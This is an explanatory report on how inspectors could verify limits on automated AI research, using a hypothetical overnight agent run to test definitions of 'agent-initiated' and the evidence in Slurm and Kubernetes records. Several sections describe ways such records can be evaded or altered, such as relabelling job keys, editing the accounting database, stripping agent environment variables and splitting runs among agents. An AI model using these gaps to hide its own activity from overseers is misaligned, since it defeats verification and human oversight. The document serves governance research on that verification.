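# Experiment trackers and cluster job records as evidence of automated AI research

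## What an inspector would look for in a laboratory's run records

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build and improve AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Any stage can be automated, to degrees ranging from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to a team of AI systems handling the whole sequence. Most of the work involves experiments, which usually run on shared clusters of expensive chips. The laboratory needs software to queue jobs on those chips and other software to store the results, and both leave records. If governments agreed to restrict automated AI research, an inspector would have good reason to ask for those records.

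Automated AI research has already made some progress. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with each new Claude model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much slack the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself.

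People set the goal and the measure of success in that test. They delegated more in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. These are a company's accounts of its own product, and Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

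### Why states might restrict it

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warns of a feedback loop. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Because many copies of the software can run at once, automating this research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. They would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again, and years of progress might then fit into months. The paper also warns that people would have little oversight of research at that pace, and that a modest lead over a rival could become decisive.

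The second fear makes this a matter between states, because a country or company that holds back alone may hand the lead to someone else. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify it. It also concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

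Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two, in lectures that Wiblin (2026) introduces in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Bentley's objection concerns how far self-improvement can go. Even if he is right, agents now design and run experiments, and an agreement would have to deal with that.

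So far, diplomacy has produced only requests. Twenty-two political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at its launch on 21 September. It asks UN member states to explore an institution that could, among other things, "enable verification". Three days later, a group of civil-society organisations urged governments, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), to limit recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. The organisations objected that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked for a common, independently verified threshold. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls on governments to invest in hardware verification to make a deal between China and the United States possible.

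None of this is binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the leaders' list, as Hindustan Times points out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. In November President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi, but jacquesthibs (2026) found little more detail in China's record of the meeting (*Trump on superintelligence*).

The inspector is hypothetical for now. The term comes from Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), where it means an employee of the international body that would check compliance. The inspector looks for restricted research. In the 2025 draft agreement on which the paper builds, that term covers both banned research and research allowed only under monitoring, but Scher uses it only for the banned kind. He observes that researchers often create a paper trail because they benefit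 from writing down their ideas and experiments. One of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue would require laboratories to keep records and hand them over on request. This would help only with laboratories that have declared themselves, since the inspector would have no records to read from a secret data centre.

### Runs, jobs and the software that records them

A *run* is one execution of an experiment, such as training a model once with fixed code and settings. A *job* is a request to a cluster for computing resources to execute a program. Each run often has its own job, but a long training run that crashes and restarts may use several. A *sweep* is a set of runs generated by a stated rule for varying chosen settings. For example, trying six learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a model) with each of five batch sizes (the number of examples the model processes per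 step) produces thirty runs.

The *scheduler*, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, is the software that queues a laboratory's jobs and assigns them to machines. Slurm's *Overview* lists three functions: granting users access to machines for a period of time, starting and monitoring their work, and managing the queue when demand exceeds the cluster's capacity. Accounting is an optional plugin. If an administrator has enabled it, Slurm keeps a lasting record of each job's submitter, timing and resources. This record is usually called the *accounting database*, although Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits* also allows it to be stored in a plain text file.

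An *experiment tracker* stores a run's settings, code version, measurements, results and notes. Researchers use it to compare runs, often by viewing curves on a shared web page. The cluster's job scheduler works the same way whatever the program computes, and a tracker can store results from a laptop as easily as from a cluster. A laboratory can therefore have full records in one system and patchy records in the other.

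An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, including launching runs, to meet a goal. A sweep program also launches runs, but it follows its rule to the end, whereas an agent can look at the first ten results, drop the idea and try something else.

### One night on the cluster

In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Mira asks an agent one evening to lower the error of a small language model. She gives it the training code and goes home. By morning the agent has launched 120 jobs. Each job executes one run and uses one GPU (the type of chip on which most AI training runs) for 20 minutes, for a total of 40 GPU-hours. If the cluster lets the agent use ten GPUs at a time, the work takes four hours.

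Forty GPU-hours is very little for a large laboratory, but a small experiment can still matter. Scher cites Barnett's investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), or the equivalent, to develop. Eight GPUs would finish Mira's whole night of work in five hours. An inspector who looked only at the largest training runs would miss it.

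The history of the forty-seventh job starts with Mira's instruction, which the agent's software saves in a *session transcript*, a running record of what she typed and what the agent wrote and did. Some hours later, the agent reads the results so far and writes in the transcript that the error falls too slowly in the first minutes of training. It decides to lengthen the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. It edits a settings file and saves the change in the laboratory's version-control system, which keeps every past version of the code. This creates a *commit*, a dated entry showing which lines changed.

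Next the agent submits the job using Mira's credentials, because it is working inside her session. The scheduler returns a job number and queues the request. Submitting the job also creates an *accounting entry*. One job may have several entries, because Slurm can split a job into steps and each step generates its own record, according to ODU HPC's *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a university's guide for its cluster users.

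When a GPU comes free, the scheduler starts the training program. Everything the program prints, including error messages, goes into an *output log* on disk. The program also opens a *tracker entry* and sends it the run's settings, then a stream of error measurements. After 20 minutes, the program saves the trained model as a *checkpoint* file and sends the final error to the tracker. The scheduler frees the GPU and completes the accounting entry. The agent reads the final error, writes in the transcript that the longer warm-up helped a little, and starts on the next idea.

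One short run now has six records: a transcript, a commit, an accounting entry, an output log, a tracker entry and a checkpoint. Several programs wrote them, and the laboratory may keep each for a different length of time. Unless the job number appears in all six, an inspector has to match them by time and account name, even though 120 very similar jobs ran within a few hours that night.

### Who launched it, who decided on it, what it was for

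The inspector has three questions about the forty-seventh job. Who launched the run? Who decided on it? What was it for?

In Mira's case, the agent launched the run through her account and decided to lengthen the warm-up, though Mira had set the goal. The run's purpose was to lower the error of a small language model, but that description may not be enough for an inspector. The laboratory may sell a small model and want to improve it, or it may be testing a training method on a small model before using it on its largest system. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers test them again with more computing. A small run can be the first step of that process. An agreement might allow the product work and forbid testing methods for the largest system, and the forty-seventh run could look identical in both cases.

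The accounting entry is most useful for the first question, but even there it identifies only a user account. According to the copy of Slurm's manual at linuxmanpag.es, ordinary users who request job records see by default only the jobs launched under their own user identifier, while an administrator sees everyone's. The inspector would therefore need administrator access, and would find Mira's identifier on all 120 jobs. That is correct for billing, since her group owes the laboratory for 40 GPU-hours whether she or the agent typed the commands. Slurm's documentation describes using the records to report resource usage and to find work that is unevenly spread across a job's tasks, neither of which requires knowing who had the idea.

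Suppose Mira had written a sweep of six learning rates, five batch sizes and four warm-up lengths instead of using the agent. She would have gone home at the same hour, and the accounting database could have held the same 120 one-GPU jobs of 20 minutes each under her name, for a total of 40 GPU-hours. But she would have decided what every run would do before she left, whereas no person decided this for any of the agent's runs.

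An experiment tracker may not show why a run was tried. Researchers keep it to find out why one run beat another or why a run failed, and to repeat the good ones, and settings and measurements are enough for that. An inspector can see that the forty-seventh run had a longer warm-up than the forty-sixth, but will learn why only if a person or the agent wrote a note, and people who remember why they started an experiment have little reason to write one.

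The transcript is probably the best evidence of who made the decisions. Chan and colleagues list as a possible benefit of automation that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Mira's agent wrote down a reason for each of the 120 changes it made in one night, which few people would do. But the laboratory may treat the transcript as a debugging aid and delete it after a few weeks, long before an inspector asks for it, while keeping the accounting entry for billing.

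A laboratory can have trouble measuring how much its AI systems did, even with records it controls. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, but says in a footnote that its attribution pipeline has gaps.

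## What makes a run agent-initiated

Mira asked for a lower error, and her agent chose and submitted the forty-seventh run. Either of them could be said to have "launched" it, because the word covers several roles that one researcher used to fill alone. Five of these roles matter here. Setting the goal means saying what the work should achieve. Choosing the experiment means deciding on the code, data and settings for a particular run. Submitting the job means sending the request to the scheduler. Approving the job means letting it go ahead when one has the power to stop it beforehand. Interpreting the result means working out what it shows and what to do next.

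A person, an agent or a fixed program, such as a timer or a sweep program, can fill any of these roles. The distinction between a fixed program and an agent is not always clear, because some sweep programs use earlier results to pick the next settings.

| Role | Person | Agent | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Mira asks for a lower error | An agent reads last month's results and decides to work on the model's arithmetic | A monitor orders a repair whenever a test score drops |
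| Choosing the experiment | Mira picks a warm-up of 200 steps | An agent picks 200 steps after reading earlier results | A sweep takes the next value on its list |
| Submitting the job | Mira types the command | An agent runs the command in her session | A timer sends the job at 2 a.m. |
| Approving it | Mira reads the settings and clicks "accept" | A second agent checks the first agent's plan | A quota check admits any job under one GPU-hour |
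| Interpreting the result | Mira compares the error curves | An agent writes that the longer warm-up helped a little | A script keeps the model with the lowest error |

In practice, these roles are already split among different parties. In Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, people supplied the problem and nine agents worked on it in parallel, sharing their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One agent's run could therefore build on another's result. It would be hard to say which agent had the idea for such a run, but no person chose the experiment.

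Approval can also be a separate step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of why agents stop work and turn to their users. In 11% of the stops, the agent wanted approval or confirmation before acting, and in another 12% it requested missing credentials or access. A laboratory can also give approval long in advance. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do at each level of human review, including no review, and one entry on such a list could approve thousands of runs before anyone has thought of them.

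### The role that decides the matter

A run is *agent-initiated* if an agent decided to make it, regardless of who set the wider goal. It is *human-directed* if a person decided its specific content, regardless of what software submitted it.

Who set the goal would be a poor test of whether a run was agent-initiated. Mira set the goal for all 120 of her runs, and people set it for the April project. A rule based only on who set the goal would count all of that work as human research until agents picked their own problems. The feedback loop that GovAI describes could begin well before then, with people setting the goals and millions of agents doing the rest.

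Who submitted a run is a poor basis for calling it agent-initiated, because the submitter is easy to change. A person can paste in commands that an agent wrote, and an agent can submit a run for which a person specified every setting. Interpretation comes after the run, so who interprets the results bears more on who chose the next experiment than on who chose this one.

The definitions still don't classify some runs clearly. If an agent decides to repeat a run for which a person chose every setting, both definitions apply. In a random search, a person sets a range for each setting and a program draws values from it, so nobody chose the exact settings of any run. It seems reasonable to call those runs human-directed, since the person fixed the possible values in advance.

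### Epoch AI's automation scale

An inspector might prefer to grade runs by degree instead of sorting them into two kinds. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale for grading automation. In it, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho list more than sixty tasks and rate each from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI systems automate it. They modelled their work on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks, but wrote their own list because they found O\*NET's entries too broad. Its first task for computer research scientists, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

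At level 0, people do not use AI for the task. At level 1, AI contributes marginally. A researcher might use it to look something up or polish a write-up, but the same people do the work in the same way. At level 2, AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything.

At level 3, AI collaborates by doing large chunks of the work under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. At level 4, AI leads by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI is autonomous and does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

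Epoch AI identifies the levels only by number. Anthropic's index of its own automation uses the scale, and coverage of the index labels the levels AL0 to AL5. AL stands for "Automation Level", according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The top level also seems to have become more demanding. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that could identify a problem, determine what work it needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. Under Epoch AI's wording, an AI system could earn a 5 for restarting crashed runs by itself, even if it never chose a problem.

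### Why the scale does not fit single runs

Mira made one high-level request and will check the results in the morning, so the night's work as a whole looks like AL4. The forty-seventh run, taken alone, looks like AL5, because no person chose it, watched it or corrected it. The rating depends on whether the inspector grades the project or the run, and the scale has no rule for choosing between them.

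A single run also involves several tasks, and each could have its own level. Epoch AI suggests that companies could sort their logs of AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". If Mira chooses an experiment without AI and an agent writes all the code, the levels are 0 for choosing and 5 for coding. If the agent chooses the experiment and Mira writes the code by hand, the levels are 5 and 0. Both runs average 2.5, although the agent initiated only the second.

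Even a correct rating for the right task does not show whether an agent initiated a particular run. A laboratory might rate the choice of experiments at AL4 because agents make most of those choices. On a given night, the agent could still choose 80 runs and Mira 40, and the inspector could not tell from the rating which 40 were hers. The rating also does not show whether anyone approved a run before it used the chips, because the human approval in AL4's definition applies to the output.

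The scale's authors built it to track automation over time, so none of this is a fault in it. They call the ratings "quite subjective" and hope that an improved version could support a trend line. The post carries a notice that it gives their views, not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole. An error of one level on one task would hardly move an average over sixty tasks, but it could change the finding on whether a laboratory had broken a treaty.

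### Five hard cases

In the simplest of the hard cases, Mira wrote one prompt and the agent chose 120 runs overnight, so all 120 are agent-initiated. That classification depends on her prompt. If she had asked for every warm-up length from 10 to 1,200 steps in increments of 10, she would have specified the sweep herself, and all 120 runs would be human-directed. If she had asked the agent to try some longer warm-ups and stop when they no longer helped, she would have chosen the idea and let the agent choose the values. On a strict reading, those runs are agent-initiated, although many researchers would call them Mira's experiment.

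Now suppose the agent has to ask first. It proposes a warm-up of 200 steps, and Mira clicks "accept". The agent chose the experiment and Mira approved it, so the run is agent-initiated with human approval. One could argue that Mira also made a decision, as a manager does when signing a purchase order that somebody else drafted. That objection has some force if she studied the proposal, and more if she picked it from a list of five. Chan and colleagues propose a survey on high-stakes decisions, such as launching large training runs, that makes a similar distinction. Staff would report separately whether people chose among AI-generated options and whether they adopted an AI recommendation without significant change.

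The click itself carries little information, because Mira could accept all 120 proposals in ten minutes at five seconds each. She would also have a reason to hurry. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers produce more experiments and decisions for people to review in the same time.

The next morning Mira notices that the forty-seventh run did well. She runs the same settings again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, to check that the result was not luck. This run is human-directed, even though the original idea was the agent's, because she knew exactly what the run contained and had her own reason for making it. If she had instead pasted in 120 settings files from the agent without opening them, the runs would be agent-initiated, because she would have contributed nothing except the submission.

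The laboratory also has a nightly job. At 2 a.m. a timer starts a short training run on the latest version of the code, to check that the day's changes have not broken anything. Nobody decided to start tonight's run, and the engineer who set the timer may have left two years ago. The run is still human-directed, because that engineer wrote the rule that fixes its content. The case is more complicated if agents wrote the day's changes, because the engineer's rule is then testing the agents' code. This would be usual at a company where AI writes most of the merged code. If an agent had set the timer on its own initiative, every nightly run would be agent-initiated until someone switched the timer off.

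If a colleague's six-day training run crashes and an agent submits a new job from the last checkpoint, the run remains human-directed. It is still the same run, because one run may use several jobs. But if the agent also lowers the learning rate to prevent another crash, it has chosen part of the run's content from that point on. The change may be a repair, or it may alter what the experiment was meant to measure. Epoch AI treats watching a run and restoring it to "a healthy trajectory" as a single group of tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that monitoring large training runs involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

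### The case that the term is too vague for a treaty

Whether a person or an agent chose to run an experiment matters for an agreement that lets people continue their research but limits how much of it they hand to agents. It would not matter under a stricter agreement that forbade the experiment whoever chose it. Scher writes about proposals of this kind, which would halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Negotiators who followed this recommendation would have to define what counts as automated.

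An opponent of writing "agent-initiated" into a treaty could argue as follows:

1. A treaty term is usable only if inspectors from rival states, given the same facts, would classify a run in the same way.
2. Whether a run is agent-initiated depends on whether a person or an agent decided on it.
3. Instructions range continuously from a full list of settings to a bare goal, and no natural point on that range marks where the decision passes to the agent.
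4. A laboratory can move its runs along the range cheaply, by rewording a prompt or adding a click, without changing the research.
5. Therefore honest laboratories would disagree about where the line falls, dishonest ones would move their runs across it, and the term is not usable.

The demand for agreement is too strong. States can tolerate a few disputed cases if most are clear and some body can rule on the rest, and Mira's original prompt is a clear case. It is also possible to set a threshold on a continuous range. Speed is continuous, and speed limits work because they replace the word "fast" with a number.

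A more serious problem is that the term is easy to evade. A person could approve every run from Mira's night in ten minutes of clicking, without changing the experiments or the results. Even without a treaty, Chan and colleagues expect that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's involvement in a decision. A treaty would add legal reasons. The argument does seem to succeed against the bare term "agent-initiated", and negotiators would do better to use something narrower that an inspector could check.

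### Narrower tests

Three candidate measures of agent initiation would work roughly as follows. Under a *prior-specification test*, a run is human-directed only if a person fixed its content before it started, either directly or through a rule that needs no judgement by an agent. Without that last condition, runs started under the rule "run whatever the agent suggests" would count as human-directed. Under an *approval test*, a run is human-directed only if a named person saw and agreed to its settings before it started. A *run count* is the number of runs agents have chosen since a person last chose or approved one. It would replace the human-directed and agent-initiated categories, and a treaty could cap it.

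| Case | Did a person specify it first? | Did a person approve it first? | Run count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 120 agent-chosen runs | No | No | Rises to 120 |
| Agent's proposal, accepted with a click | No | Yes | Returns to 0 |
| Mira repeats the agent's settings | Yes | Yes | Returns to 0 |
| Nightly job on a timer | Yes, by a rule | No, not individually | Unchanged |
| Agent restarts a crashed run, settings unchanged | Yes | No, not the restart | Unchanged |
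| Agent restarts it with a lower learning rate | Not fully | No | Rises by 1 |

The prior-specification test is probably the best of the three for single runs, because a dated settings file from a person could settle many cases. But it wrongly attributes some runs to the agent and others to the person. A run counts as the agent's even if Mira spends an hour studying the agent's proposal and accepts it for good reasons, and it counts as hers even if she copies the agent's settings into her own file without thinking.

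The test also needs a definition of "content". A workable one might cover whatever distinguishes the run from the runs the laboratory will compare it with. In the forty-seventh run, that would be the longer warm-up. If the definition required a person to have written all the code, almost every run at a company like Anthropic would fail. If it covered only the settings file, the test would miss a new idea that an agent put in the code without changing the settings.

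An approval test is easier to administer, since a laboratory can set the scheduler to refuse any job without an approval. Its main error is that it counts a job as approved even when someone clicked "approve" without reading the request. Chan and colleagues warn that human review may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, making the companies hard to compare. The test also treats nightly jobs and 3 a.m. restarts as unapproved, although neither involves a new idea. A laboratory would need a standing approval to exempt them, and it could extend that approval to cover much more.

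The run count comes closest to measuring what the treaty is concerned about, which is long stretches of research in which no person decides anything. But it treats all agent-chosen runs alike, so an agent that repeats one experiment with 120 random seeds gets the same count as one that tries 120 new ideas. A laboratory could also keep the count low by splitting a night's runs among ten agents, with 12 runs each. If the treaty counted runs by project instead, the laboratory could split the project. A careless click by a person would also reset the count to zero.

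An engineer could not calculate the right cap. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a similar difficulty in the talks on banning nuclear tests. The numbers the two sides proposed were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. A treaty on automated research could have a similar gap. None of the three tests for agent initiation would flag an experiment that an agent devised and a person typed in, and an inspector could find the agent's part in it only by looking at what the person had read beforehand.

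## What schedulers and accounting databases show about who launched a job

All three tests depend on what happened before a run started, but the scheduler's record begins only when a request for computing reaches the cluster. The record can still narrow an inspector's search, because every job on a Slurm cluster comes from a user's login. How much it helps depends on which fields the software fills in automatically, which the submitter writes, and what the laboratory chooses to keep.

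### From the command to the database

Mira's agent launches the forty-seventh run by typing sbatch, Slurm's command for submitting a script, in her session. The command sends the request to slurmctld, the program that controls the cluster, which must determine whose request it is. By default, it uses MUNGE, a service that authenticates the numeric user ID under which a command ran. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, documents this default in *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main settings file. The agent's commands run under Mira's user ID, so MUNGE authenticates the request as hers.

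When the job starts, slurmctld sends a message to SlurmDBD, a program that writes to a MySQL or MariaDB database. When the job ends, slurmctld sends another. The start message includes the job script and environment variables (named values that a program inherits from the session that launched it) if the laboratory has chosen to store them. The completion message includes the submitter's comment, so if the comment changed while the job was running, the database would probably receive only the final version.

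A job's record can also fail to reach the database, or disappear from it later. SchedMD notes that an option called nojobs turns off job records even on a cluster with accounting enabled. If SlurmDBD stops responding, slurmctld queues the records and sends them later, but according to Slurm's accounting guide, slurmctld starts dropping messages once the queue is full.

A laboratory can set Slurm to delete old job records. With PurgeJobsAfter=12months, Slurm deletes jobs more than 12 months old at the beginning of each month. It can copy them to an archive file first, but by default it does not, according to Arch Linux's *slurmdbd.conf(5)*, a copy of the manual from 2024. Stored scripts and environments are handled the same way unless the laboratory sets them separately, according to ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*. An inspector who came 14 months after Mira's night might find no record of it, even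 if nobody had tried to hide anything.

### The fields that bear on origin

SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads the accounting database, lists over a hundred fields. Most measure things like memory, disk and processor use. The fields below, together with the stored script, can help show where a job came from.

| Field | Contents | Who supplies it | Can it change after the job ends? |
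|---|---|---|---|
| User, UID | Login name and its number | Slurm, from authentication | No |
| Account | The budget the job draws on | Submitter, or a default | No |
| WCKey | A free label for grouping jobs across budgets | Submitter, or a default | Yes |
| JobName | The job's name | Submitter, or a default | No |
| Submit | Time of submission | Slurm | Resets if the job goes back into the queue |
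| Start, End | Times the job began and finished | Slurm | End can change in a repair |
| AllocTRES | Processors, memory, GPUs and so on | Slurm | Yes |
| WorkDir | Directory in which the job runs | Submitter, or a default | No |
| SubmitLine | The full command that submitted the job | Slurm, copying the submitter | No |
| Comment | Free text, if the laboratory stores it | Submitter | Yes, by the job's owner |
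| AdminComment | Free text | Administrator | Yes, by an administrator |
| Extra | Free text, if the laboratory stores it | Submitter | Yes, by the job's owner |
| Job script | The script itself, if the laboratory stores it | Submitter | No |

In Slurm, "Account" means a project or budget, while the login is called the "User". Mira's group may have an Account called small-lm that she and six colleagues all charge jobs to.

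User and UID are the strongest evidence of origin in the table, since Slurm takes them from authentication and not from anything the submitter typed. But authentication establishes only which login sent the request. According to Slurm's guide for administrators, a given user name "should refer to the same person" on every machine that reports to the database. Slurm has no way to enforce this naming instruction, and a laboratory departs from it by giving a login to an agent or letting an agent use a person's login.

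The WCKey, short for Workload Characterization Key, looks more promising, although the submitter chooses it. A laboratory could require every job to carry the key "person" or "agent", and Slurm can refuse jobs without a valid key. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for the command that edits accounting data, also describes an option for renaming keys on jobs already in the database. The option works on many jobs at once, so an administrator could easily relabel a year of agent jobs.

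The free-text fields have a similar weakness. Mira could type "agent chose this" in the Comment, or leave it blank, and change it a month later. SchedMD also describes a newer field, KV, which holds up to 1 MiB of structured data. That is enough to record who asked for a job and why, but the job's owner can replace the data after the job has ended. Only administrators can change AdminComment, and Slurm always stores it. A laboratory that wanted a label its researchers could not edit might put it there, for instance through a program with administrator rights.

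### Times and resource figures

Slurm records the times itself, but they can be misleading. If a machine fails and Slurm returns Mira's job to the queue at 3 a.m., the Submit field resets to 3 a.m. By default, sacct shows only the latest record of a job, so an inspector would think the job was submitted at that hour. The inspector can find the original time by requesting duplicate records. The Restarts field counts how often the job has gone back into the queue, so a value above zero is a reason to check for duplicates.

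End can also be wrong without anyone intending it. Slurm sometimes loses track of a job, and an operator can then close the orphaned record with a repair command, which sets End to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. A job that used a GPU for six days could appear to have finished as soon as it started.

AllocTRES should hold the GPU count, but Slurm doesn't track GPUs by default. It tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and several other resources, and an administrator has to add GPUs. A laboratory that charges its groups for GPU time will have done so. SchedMD also gives a way to change the resource figures of a completed job, and warns that "the original value will be lost afterwards". However, a later sentence on the same page omits these figures from its list of the only fields that can change after completion.

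The "No" entries in the table describe only what Slurm's own editing command allows. The data sits in an ordinary database on a machine the laboratory controls, and anyone with the database password and write access could change any value directly. The fields the system fills in are therefore good evidence if the concern is a careless researcher, but much weaker evidence if the laboratory wants to deceive.

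### Whether the script survives

SubmitLine records the command that submitted the job, including the names of any script and settings file, but not the contents of those files. If the agent later overwrites the settings file with a new warm-up length, the command in the database will still look the same.

Storing the script would help, but Slurm does this only if an administrator has turned it on. Even the few sites that have described their settings publicly differ. Poelmans (2022), in *Where is the documentation for saving batch script*, told other Slurm users that his site stored comments, environments and scripts. DelVento (2023), in *enabling job script archival*, had been storing only comments and was about to add environments and scripts. An inspector at DelVento's cluster would have found scripts only for jobs run after that change.

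These options are fairly recent. HMS Research Computing (2017), in *Requested fields for slurmdb*, asked on behalf of Harvard Medical School for accounting records to include the command and working directory, "for a more complete accounting for each job". Two years later, in the discussion under SchedMD's *Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, a user named Andy Georges recommended outside tools for saving scripts, including one he had written, and did not immediately favour putting scripts into the database.

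A stored script may still contain little information about the experiment. A typical training script requests a GPU, loads some software and starts a program, and the idea under test is in the program or its settings file, so all 120 of Mira's jobs could use the same ten-line script.

The stored environment can reveal more about who launched a job. Some agent software sets its own variables in the session where it runs commands, and sbatch normally passes these to the job. If Mira's agent did this, its name could appear in the stored environment even though the User field lists Mira. However, an agent or a person could remove the variable before submitting the job, and the variable would also appear if a person submitted the job from a session that the agent's software had opened.

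Slurm also has an optional plugin that writes the submission options and environment variables to the machine's system log. SchedMD cautions that the logged values may differ from those slurmctld received, because another plugin can alter them in between. No plugin of this type runs by default.

### The forty-seventh job as a database row

Suppose the laboratory tracks GPUs and WCKeys and stores comments, but not scripts or environments. The constructed row below is for the forty-seventh job. The middle column shows what the row contains if the job comes from Mira's login, and the right-hand column shows what it contains if the agent has its own login.

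| Field | Submitted with Mira's credentials | Submitted with the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 8812047 | 8812047 |
| User | mira | svc-agent-03 |
| UID | 20417 | 31003 |
| Account | small-lm | small-lm |
| WCKey | pretraining | pretraining |
| JobName | warmup200 | warmup200 |
| Submit | 2026-10-06, 23:14:31 | 2026-10-06, 23:14:31 |
| Start | 2026-10-06, 23:20:05 | 2026-10-06, 23:20:05 |
| End | 2026-10-06, 23:40:05 | 2026-10-06, 23:40:05 |
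| AllocTRES | 8 CPUs, 64 GB memory, 1 GPU, 1 node | 8 CPUs, 64 GB memory, 1 GPU, 1 node |
| WorkDir | /projects/small-lm | /projects/small-lm |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --job-name=warmup200 train.sh warmup200.yaml | sbatch --job-name=warmup200 train.sh warmup200.yaml |
| Comment | (empty) | (empty) |
| AdminComment | (empty) | (empty) |
| Extra | (empty) | (empty) |

In the middle column, User and UID show that the request came from Mira's login. Account shows who pays, and WCKey suggests that the laboratory counts the job as pretraining research, if whoever set that default was careful. The three times show that the job waited about five and a half minutes and ran for 20. An inspector might learn from a door log that Mira had gone home by 23:14, but people also submit jobs from home. Multiplying AllocTRES by the running time gives a third of a GPU-hour.

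JobName, WorkDir and SubmitLine contain the most information about the experiment. They suggest that somebody tried a warm-up of 200 steps in the small-lm project, but they don't show whether the agent picked 200 after reading earlier results or Mira wrote it on a list before she left. The three text fields are empty, as one would expect from either a busy researcher or an agent that nobody told to fill them in.

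Now suppose Mira had stayed at her desk and typed the command herself at 23:14:31. Every field in the row would be the same. MUNGE would authenticate the same user ID, slurmctld would receive the same request, and the cluster would do the same work. The row doesn't record whether Mira or the agent's software issued the command, because the scheduler never received that information.

An agent might choose longer job names than the researcher does, or submit jobs faster than anyone can type. An inspector can only see these habits by comparing many job records.

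The right-hand column shows who submitted the job more clearly than the middle column does. The submitter, svc-agent-03, is a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the laboratory keeps a list of its service accounts, the inspector can separate these jobs from the rest with one query.

But the record no longer names Mira. The Account field narrows the search to her group of seven, but if they all use svc-agent-03, the row doesn't show which of them gave the instruction. The new login also shows only who submitted the job, not who decided what to run. Runs that Mira specified but the agent submitted would appear under svc-agent-03, and runs that the agent chose but Mira submitted would appear under mira.

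### The same job on Kubernetes

Kubernetes divides the work of launching a job among more programs, and its records are harder to follow. A user describes the workload in an object, such as a Job, and sends it to the cluster's API server. Other programs, called *controllers*, detect the new object and arrange for the workload to run. The training program runs in a *Pod*, the unit that Kubernetes places on a machine.

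The Kubernetes API server can write an *audit event* for every request. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists seven questions that these events are meant to answer, including "who initiated it?", where "it" means a request to the API server. The server logs nothing unless an administrator supplies a policy file that specifies what to log.

Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines the audit log's fields. User is the authenticated identity that sent the request, so it corresponds to Slurm's User. The verb is the action, such as "create" or "delete", and the object reference gives the type and name of its target. Timestamps mark when the request arrived and when it reached each later stage.

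The *user agent* field is a string that describes the client program, such as kubectl, the standard Kubernetes command-line tool. A laboratory's agent software could have a distinctive string, which could help identify agents. But the client supplies this text, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that it "must not be trusted". An agent that runs kubectl in Mira's session would also send the same string as Mira's own kubectl commands.

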